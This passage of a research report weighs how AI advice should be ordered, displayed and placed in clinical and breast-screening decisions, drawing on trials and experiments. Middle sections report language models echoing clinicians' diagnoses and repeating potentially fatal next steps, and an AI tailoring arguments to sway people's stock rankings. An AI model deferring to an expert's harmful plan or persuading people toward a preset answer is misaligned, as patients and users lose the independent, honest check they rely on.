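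AI-first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings about which radiologists normally agree most, accuracy with AI-first was 96% when the AI was right, against 94% with AI-second. When the AI was wrong, it was 62% against 66%. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and that AI-first gains *g* points of accuracy when it is right and loses *l* points when it is wrong. AI-first is then more accurate on average if

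*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 4, AI-first does better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI in the experiment was right on 94% of all findings, and AI-first was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%, although a difference that small could be chance. The formula counts every error equally, so a team that fears one kind of error much more than another should work out the gain and loss for that kind separately. On findings that needed immediate care, radiologists reported what the AI had flagged about equally often in either order (67% and 65%).

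### A randomised trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of the two orders with doctors. It included 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor proposed three diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and recommended up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

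The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on each diagnosis. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group used it from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided what to change.

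Doctors with their usual resources scored 75% on average, the AI-second group 82% and the AI-first group 85%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could not determine whether AI-first has a smaller advantage.

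The 75% was the AI-second group's score before they used the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their improvement might therefore have come from looking at the case a second time, which doctors can do without AI.

The paper gives three figures for the AI alone: an average of 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion and 90% in the abstract. The average is the right one to compare with the doctors' scores, which are also averages. The AI alone scored higher than both groups, but the differences were not statistically significant.

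Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions matter most to a patient, so the result deserves a follow-up. But it was a secondary outcome, and the researchers tested it with a simple t-test, without the adjustments for differences between cases and doctors that they made for the overall score. They describe their findings as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory", so press accounts that say one order is better go beyond the paper.

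In the AI-second group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor used the AI and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four. The researchers could count these declines only because the doctors had recorded an answer before using the AI. AI advice may have made as many answers worse in the AI-first group, but nobody could have identified them.

AI-second took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. The extra step did not seem to annoy the doctors much, since about 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably liked AI more than most doctors do.

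### The AI can anchor on the expert

The same trial suggests that AI-second can make the AI's analysis less independent. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues later checked a random sample of 58 encounters, half from each group, drawn from two of the six cases. In the AI-second half, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In the AI-first half, where the model had not seen a doctor's answer, its analysis included all three diagnoses from a matched AI-second doctor 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

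A doctor in this position may think that the AI has confirmed her diagnosis when it has partly repeated what she told it. This might also explain why AI-second did not do better in the trial, although the researchers did not test that.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases to eight language models, some in several settings, for a total of 21 variants. Working alone, the models listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs. After seeing the clinician's reasoning, they did so in 93.5% of runs, despite being told to do their own analysis.

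Whether seeing the clinician's list helped the models depended on whether it included the correct diagnosis. When it did, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they did without the list, although some of that gain came from copying. When the list was misleading and left the correct diagnosis out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o almost 30 points less often. An AI that sees an expert's answer first therefore tends to agree with her when she is right, but may fail to correct her when she is wrong.

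GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting repeated 11%. When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

A simpler safeguard is to give the model only the case, save its answer, and then show it the expert's view. Software can collect that first answer in the background while the expert is still working. The radiologist's opinion can't influence mammography software that analyses only the images.

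### When the AI is the first reader

In double reading, the second reader sometimes sees the first reader's judgement. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether it matters if the first reader is a person or an AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. Because the radiologists always saw these marks before making their own judgement, the experiment does not compare judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after.

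The final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when an AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The difference was largely due to the software's lower specificity, which was 71.5% against 84.5% for the human first readers, though it caught about as many cancers as they did. The second readers removed some of its false alarms, but not enough to close the gap. The researchers estimated that in ordinary screening, 208 women in 1,000 would be recalled after an AI first reader and 168 after a human one. Both rates are far above those of real programmes, partly because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

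The radiologists did not defer to the AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. Second readers corrected more mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19.1% against 13.6%). But second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human had marked.

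These radiologists had read a one-page summary of the software's accuracy and common failures, whereas those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had just seen their AI get ten cases in a row right. What experts know about an AI beforehand may therefore matter as much as when they see its answer.

Second readers were also better at clearing the first reader's false alarms than at finding the cancers the first reader had missed. Across all the readings, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and caught 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). The missed cancers were probably harder to see, so anchoring may not be the cause. Even so, a team that is mainly worried about missed cancers should not rely on someone who starts from another reader's marks to find them.

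### Which order suits which purpose

Having experts judge a case before they see the AI's answer suits a team that wants an independent check, or wants to find out whether its AI advice helps. It also suits inexperienced staff, because wrong suggestions influenced them most in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. Some screening programmes go further and never show the original readers the AI's output.

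Recording a first judgement won't do much good if experts then ignore the AI. The veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed. A team whose experts judge cases before seeing the AI's answer should therefore decide in advance how to handle disagreements. For example, it could send each disputed case to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

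Showing doctors the AI's answer first is reasonable when the purpose is to widen the range of diagnoses or next steps they consider, especially if someone else will review the decision. The 8.9-point advantage in the trial only tentatively supports this. Having doctors judge first might work just as well if the model analysed the case without seeing their answer, but the trial did not test that version.

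If an AI is used to criticise an expert's plan, the expert has to make the plan first. The system should still save the model's analysis of the case before the model is given the plan, so that the expert can tell whether the model reached the same conclusion independently.

The time added by a first judgement matters most in high-volume work. An extra minute is tolerable on a written case that takes ten, but readers in the eye-tracking study spent only about 25 to 34 seconds on a mammogram. In screening, the first judgement could be a single click for "normal" or "recall" before the AI's marks appear. If that is still too slow, the team can ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases, which would still show how often the AI output changes an expert's mind and whether the change is for the better.

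## What should the AI's output show?

An AI system can present the same analysis of a case as a single recommendation, a score, a list of options or a critique of the expert's own plan, with or without an explanation or a link to the evidence. In experiments, lists and explanations have often made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad, even though giving the expert more to think about seems cautious.

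### One recommendation or several options

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting an AI tool's advice on these decisions.

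The tool finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and groups them by which of twelve treatment plans they received. Each plan combines one of four fluid choices with one of three vasopressor choices. The tool recommends the plan with the lowest share of patients who died in hospital. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the original doctors had done. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

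In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians each chose treatments for at least four of six complex cases, with AI advice on all but one of the cases they decided. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment. Others saw "options to consider" (the two or three plans with the lowest estimated risk) or "options to avoid" (the one to three plans with the highest). Five sepsis specialists had already rated every possible plan without seeing the AI output. A decision counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

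| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice did significantly better or worse than no advice. Showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid, but its lead over showing options to consider could be due to chance.

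Physicians who saw the recommendations did surprisingly well, given that most of the recommendations were poor. The share who chose the tool's plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, so they were not simply ignoring the tool. This rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, more physicians seem to have chosen a neighbouring plan, one step away from the recommended one, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. In those cases, neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so the explanation is plausible but still needs its own test.

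Seeing a list of options to consider raised how often physicians chose a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5%. Again, the size of the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the list was poor, physicians who saw it chose one of its plans 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for physicians without AI, so the list led some physicians to choose plans they would otherwise almost never have picked.

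Showing physicians which options to avoid had little overall effect on their choices, partly because they rarely chose those plans anyway. But when the tool listed a good plan as one to avoid, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 physicians said that advice on what not to do was less helpful than advice on what to do.

A team should be careful about applying these results to other decisions. A doctor can adjust parts of a treatment plan, so she can use a poor recommendation as a starting point, but a radiologist can only accept or reject a recommendation to recall a woman.

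Lists did not do well in radiology either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists with the list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, which could be chance. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, their answer matched it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was correct. With a single wrong diagnosis, the figure was 25% to 31%. A list may suggest that the AI has already weighed the alternatives, though the experiment didn't test this.

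How often experts choose from an AI's list is weak evidence of whether the list helps them. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top item 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so these figures measure agreement with the AI and would be high whether the list was good or clinicians followed a bad one.

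### What a confidence figure means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted result occurs. Of 100 cases marked 80% likely, about 80 should be positive. If only 60 are, the software is overconfident. In symbols, calibration means P(positive | score = *s*) = *s* for every score *s* the software gives.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Software that gave every woman in English screening a score of 1.2%, the overall share with cancer, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which women to recall.

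A score can also lose its calibration when the software is used on a new group of patients. Suppose a score is four times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. In a test set where half the women have cancer, 80% of the women with that score will have cancer. In a screening programme where one woman in 100 has cancer, only about 4% of women with that score will. A hospital can check for this by grouping its own past cases by score and counting how many in each group had cancer.

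Some scores aren't probabilities. A suspicion score of 35 out of 100 on a mammogram doesn't necessarily mean a 35% chance of cancer, so the display should show whether the score is a probability.

An AI's stated confidence can help people decide when to rely on it. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a doctoral thesis (Zhang, 2025), notes that it has repeatedly done so in experiments, but that AI systems are often wrong with high confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment on checking factual claims in which people followed the AI more often when it expressed high certainty. That is sensible if the certainty is calibrated, but if it isn't, people are least likely to catch the AI's most confident mistakes.

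The output should also show how much data is behind each estimate. The sepsis tool divided 100 similar patients among twelve plans, or about eight per plan on average. With eight patients, one more death raises the estimated risk by 12.5 percentage points. A physician who reads only that the advice is based on 100 similar patients may think it more reliable than it is.

### Why explanations persuade, and when they help

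An AI's explanation for a wrong answer can sound as convincing as its explanation for a right one. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept right advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People with no experience of AI who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations evidently did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

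An explanation like this can still raise accuracy if the AI is right in most disagreements. So if decisions improve after a hospital adds explanations, that doesn't show that its staff now catch more of the AI's errors.

Zhang's experiments suggest that explanations fail partly because readers already need some idea of the answer to judge whether the AI relied on the right evidence. In one experiment, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each subject's profession. The AI gave a recommendation, and for some participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies, but it helped less as the biographies became harder and tended to increase over-reliance for the hardest.

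Explanations are more useful when they make an error cheap to verify. Zhang cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they lowered the cost of checking the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *q*, following a wrong answer does harm *L*, and a check that would reveal the error costs effort *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *c*

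An explanation that makes the AI's output easier to check makes it worthwhile to check more cases. A radiologist can check "This mass has grown since the last mammogram" in seconds if the two images are side by side, but she can't easily check a statement that the texture of the tissue raised the score.

Experts can benefit from explanations that match how they think. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared AI predictions with and without such explanations. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) among 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. However, while 34 dermatologists did better with the explanations, 20 did worse.

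Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results in the radiology experiment. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% without. Among cases where the AI was equally correct in every format, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, because it left out the cases where the format made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still produced the best results.

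Asking experts whether they trust an explanation won't show how much it influences them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably differ. The stocks had no correct order, so the experiment measured only persuasion.

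### Links to the evidence

Linking a claim to the passage or image region meant to support it lets experts find some errors very quickly. If a summary states that a patient has no allergies but the linked note lists a penicillin allergy, anyone who opens the note can see the mistake. In the claim-checking experiment, some participants found the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the evidence.

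Experts may not check the AI's explanation, though. In the radiology experiment, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI about as often when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct. Showing the exact source passage next to the claim can make checking easier, because the expert doesn't have to search a ten-page letter for it.

Marks on an image need particular care. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did. A misplaced mark may therefore do more harm than a wrong sentence, and it can cause further confusion when a case reaches arbitration.

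Links can't show what the AI left out of a summary, since every sentence in the summary may have a correct link. To find an omission, someone has to know the record or read it.

### An AI that criticises the expert's choice

An AI can also respond to an expert's plan without offering one of its own. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI that helps one person decide. 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's output, then gave a final answer.

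The "recommender" gave its own answer and highlighted words for and against it. The "analyser" showed evidence for and against every category and identified the two most likely without choosing between them. The "devil's advocate" gave arguments against the participant's choice, even when the AI's own answer was the same, and suggested another category to consider. In a pilot, people working alone got about 80% of the items right. Some participants worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time and others with one that was right 65% of the time.

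With the stronger AI, participants were most accurate with the recommender. The analyser and the devil's advocate both led to more under-reliance, because participants missed right answers that the recommender would have given them. With the weaker AI, the analyser and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance compared with the recommender, but the devil's advocate again increased under-reliance. Participants were most accurate with the analyser, although only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant.

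The devil's advocate was at a disadvantage because it objected whether or not the AI disagreed. If people are right on 80% of items, four out of five of its objections are to correct answers. People also could not tell from an objection whether the AI disagreed with them. An AI that objected only when its own analysis differed would be more informative, but experts might then take the absence of an objection as approval. Ma and colleagues did not test that version.

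If the system has saved the AI's own analysis of the case, showing it beside the critique lets a doctor tell whether the AI had reached a different conclusion or objected only because it was asked to. An ordinary recommendation may also prompt doctors to think again. In the sepsis experiment, seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reconsider it, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

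### Several AIs at once

A team could also compare answers from several AI systems. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. With five, it will be right 84% of the time. Real systems often learn from similar data and make similar mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people benefit from panels of AIs. The 260 participants in their main experiment each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time.

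With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. In a second experiment, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy.

Participants were much more likely to follow a panel of three AIs when it was unanimous. On the income task, participants who were right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI dissented from a wrong majority. Dissent also made participants less likely to correct their own mistakes. Those who were wrong switched to a correct unanimous answer 90% of the time, but to a correct majority answer only 46% of the time. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them often improved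 accuracy, even though it also led to over-reliance.

When one of five AIs dissented, people switched to the majority answer less often on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the panel split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. The near-even split may have confused them more than it informed them.

When two AI assessments agree, they are more likely to be right only to the extent that they are independent. The AI in the used-car experiment assessed each car from its photos and separately from its specifications, then combined the two assessments. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, while seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Before a hospital displays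 agreement between AI systems, it should therefore check on past cases how often the systems are right when they agree.

### What a display should always carry

The display should list the data the AI was not given, to help experts recognise "broken leg" cases, where they have information that it lacks.

In the sepsis cases, physicians could read examination findings and imaging reports that the tool did not use. One patient, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, had very low blood pressure, which is a reason to give fluid, but she also had faint crackles in her lungs, which can be a sign of too much fluid. Her blood chemistry and lactate results were not back yet. A line reading "Not used: physical examination. Not yet available: chemistry, lactate" would have shown the physician where their own knowledge counted most. Listing the data the tool did use also helps, because a doctor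 who knows the tool has already accounted for the low blood pressure is less likely to count it twice.

The physicians noticed these gaps. In their comments, 22 mentioned contextual information, such as bedside assessments, that would help them decide. Seventeen said the tool would not be useful unless it took in more of this information, and 10 wanted to know which clinical features it used.

A display for a tool like this should also carry:

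- what the score or recommendation means, and how many past cases it rests on
- how often the tool is right on cases like this one, since good average results can hide poor results on complex cases
- a link from each factual claim to its source
- any reasonable answers that the tool can't give

The sepsis tool could recommend only its twelve plans, none of which were conditional. Physicians could also choose conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The specialists had rated these plans too.

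All this information could make the advice hard to find. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting the user open the rest. The list of data the AI hasn't seen should stay on the first screen, because a doctor won't look for a gap she doesn't know about.

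## Where should AI sit when several readers and a panel decide?

Breast-screening programmes and researchers have tried AI before the human readers, after them and in place of one of them. In the five studies below, each arrangement found at least as many cancers as ordinary double reading. The arrangements differed much more in how many extra cases they sent to arbitration. One study found that arbitrators rejected most of the AI's correct early warnings.

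To compare the arrangements, imagine a mammogram with a small, faint tumour. The software rates it as highly suspicious, but most radiologists working alone would pass it as normal.

### One reader or two, depending on the score

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden used software to sort mammograms before anyone read them. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and all the others went to one (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

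The software gives the mammogram with the faint tumour a score of 10. Both radiologists see the score before they read the images, and they look through the images before turning on the software's marks. If the score is in the top 1%, they have instructions to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. A radiologist who is unsure can refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. If the software had given the mammogram a 4, only one radiologist would have read it, with a reassuring score and no marks.

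The researchers deliberately showed the score early so that radiologists would recall fewer women in the low-scoring group, where cancer is rare, and miss fewer cancers in the high-scoring group. They called this a "beneficial bias". It relies on radiologists anchoring on the score, so it helps only to the extent that the score is accurate.

A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to double reading without AI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. They found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 they found in the group without AI. They recalled 83 more women in the AI group, but only seven more who did not have cancer.

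Human readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed (2,023 against 1,958), so even if each meeting took as long as five readings, the saving in time would still be about 40%.

The radiologists dismissed many of the software's flags themselves, so meetings did not multiply. Even among the women whose examinations had the highest scores, they recalled only 38.9%.

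The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it as they learned what happened to the women they had recalled. Chance could also explain part of the change.

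### Did the Swedish trial reduce missed cancers?

The MASAI trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers in the two years after screening, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer are missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

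The researchers aimed to show that AI was non-inferior, meaning it did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so the trial met its goal. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them.

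Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI (82) than without it (93), but a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. The results better support the still impressive claim that, with AI, more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two, with no sign of extra missed cancers.

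### A warning after the radiologist's own reading

In PRAIM, the German study, two radiologists still read every mammogram. If one of them marks the faint tumour as normal in the AI viewer, she gets the alert described earlier and can then send the case to the consensus conference or keep her reading. If neither uses the viewer, nobody sees the alert.

In the AI group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls. Of these recalls, 204 (about 38%) found a cancer, twice the usual share. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

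PRAIM was not randomised, and the way it formed its groups could have invalidated the comparison. It counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two readers chose to submit the report from the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither did. The worklist already showed which examinations the software had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest.

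They had practical reasons. The AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, which is useful for difficult cases. Annotations also did not transfer well between viewers, which was awkward in consensus conferences. As a result, the control group received more than its share of suspicious mammograms.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that it would end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each one in the control group by *e*.

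If a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 90 of every 100 tagged examinations, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so the weights in each group add up to 9. Examinations from a pair that always uses the AI viewer get a weight of zero, because that pair has no examinations without the viewer to compare them with.

With the correction, the recall rate in the AI group went from clearly higher than in the control group to slightly lower, and the gap in cancer detection widened. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recalled 44.5 and 38.4 women per 1,000. After it, they found 6.7 and 5.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 and 38.3 women per 1,000.

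The researchers tested the method on a placebo intervention, and it correctly found almost no effect. However, it can't remove bias caused by unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer, for example if a radiologist switched after noticing something odd in an image. PRAIM is strong evidence that the arrangement works across 12 sites and 119 radiologists, but MASAI is better evidence of how much AI contributes.

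PRAIM did not remove any readings either. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. The paper's 56.7% cut in workload is for a hypothetical scenario in which nobody reads the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among those examinations.

### AI output after the readers have finished

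Two studies kept the AI output from both readers until they had finished. In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, when both readers pass a faint tumour as normal but the software would have recalled the woman, further reviewers look again with the suspect area marked.

The other study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used the software as a third reader at six sites in Germany. Any mammogram that received the software's top score went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. Nobody saw the AI output before that meeting, which was made up of two readers and a programme director.

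In Aberdeen, the software flagged 1,345 of 10,889 examinations for another look. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine reading had found. Four of those 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, so the extra review also corrected decisions made by the service's own panel.

The extra reviews were quick. The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of them and recalled only seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. Their most common reason for not recalling a woman (54%) was that the area looked much the same in older images.

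A check that comes after the decision can't save work. When Aberdeen used one live, workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues also report a workload saving of up to 31%, but for a partly simulated version in which the software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a mammogram is normal. The 31% assumes that one person does each extra review. The service used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively.

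In the third-reader study of 15,356 women, the number of cancers found rose from 105 to 115. The software missed 13 of the 115, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The radiologists found all 13, which is a reason to be careful about removing a reader.

### Who deals with the false alarms

The table compares each arrangement, as used in practice, with double reading without AI. The programmes differ in which women they invite and how readily they recall them, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

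| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cases for the panel per 1,000 | Work of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 → 6.4 | 19 → 21 | 37 → 38 | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38 → 37 | 111 → 113 | Two readings for every case, as before |
| GEMINI, live part | 9.7 → 10.7 | 45 → 50 | 124 extra reviews | 6% more |
| Third reader | 6.8 → 7.5 | 45 → 55 | 91 → 147 | Two readings for every case, as before |

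According to the manufacturer, MASAI and the third-reader study used the same algorithm. But the number of consensus cases rose by 3% in MASAI, in Sweden, and by 61% in the third-reader study, in Germany.

Most of the software's flags are false alarms, and someone has to dismiss them. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, the radiologist reading the mammogram could do so immediately because she could see the software's score and marks. In the third-reader study, the radiologists didn't know about the flags, so all 1,223 examinations with the top score went to the panel. The panel's workload stayed steady in PRAIM, much as in MASAI, because individual radiologists there rejected about half the warnings before they reached a consensus conference.

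Letting one radiologist dismiss flags takes little time, but whether a correct flag is acted on may then depend on her judgement alone. Keeping the AI output from the readers takes more panel time, but it preserves two opinions that the software has not influenced. For each extra cancer detected, the third-reader study needed 86 more consensus cases and 15 more recalls, while Aberdeen needed 122 extra reviews, most of them very short, but only five more recalls.

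### AI as the second reader in the NHS

Britain has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so the NHS has an obvious reason to let software replace the second reader. If the human reader then passes a mammogram with a faint tumour as normal but the software recommends a recall, the case goes to arbitration. How the arbitrators treat the software's recommendation therefore matters a great deal.

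Earlier studies had mostly simulated that step. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), had people do it. The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They excluded 4,354 women whose images Google's software was not designed to read and 44 with unclear records, which left 45,602.

They then compared two versions of double reading. The human arm used the opinions the two original readers had recorded at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the software's. In both arms, pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers arbitrated the cases afresh, 8,732 in all. The arbitrators studied the current and older images before seeing the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the software's marks. Only one of the 22 had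 used AI before, but all had watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 example cases.

The researchers knew which women developed cancer over the following 39 months, so they could check whether either arm would have caught cancers that the original readers had missed. The table shows the share of women with cancer whom each arm flagged for recall, and the share of healthy women it cleared. Before arbitration, a woman counted as flagged if either reader flagged her.

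| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

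After arbitration, the two arms performed about equally. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, which met the study's test of non-inferiority. These figures are low because they count cancers found up to three years later. The AI arm would have found 7.8 cancers and recalled 39 women per 1,000, compared with 7.6 and 42 in the human arm, but both differences could be due to chance.

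Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, about twice as many as the human arm. After arbitration, 12 were still flagged, only four more than in the human arm. The software could have helped find many of these cancers earlier, but the panels dismissed most of the flags.

### Did the panels make a mistake?

The arbitrators overruled the software in 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of the cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found the other 52. But the arbitrators also correctly overruled the software in 2,307 healthy women.

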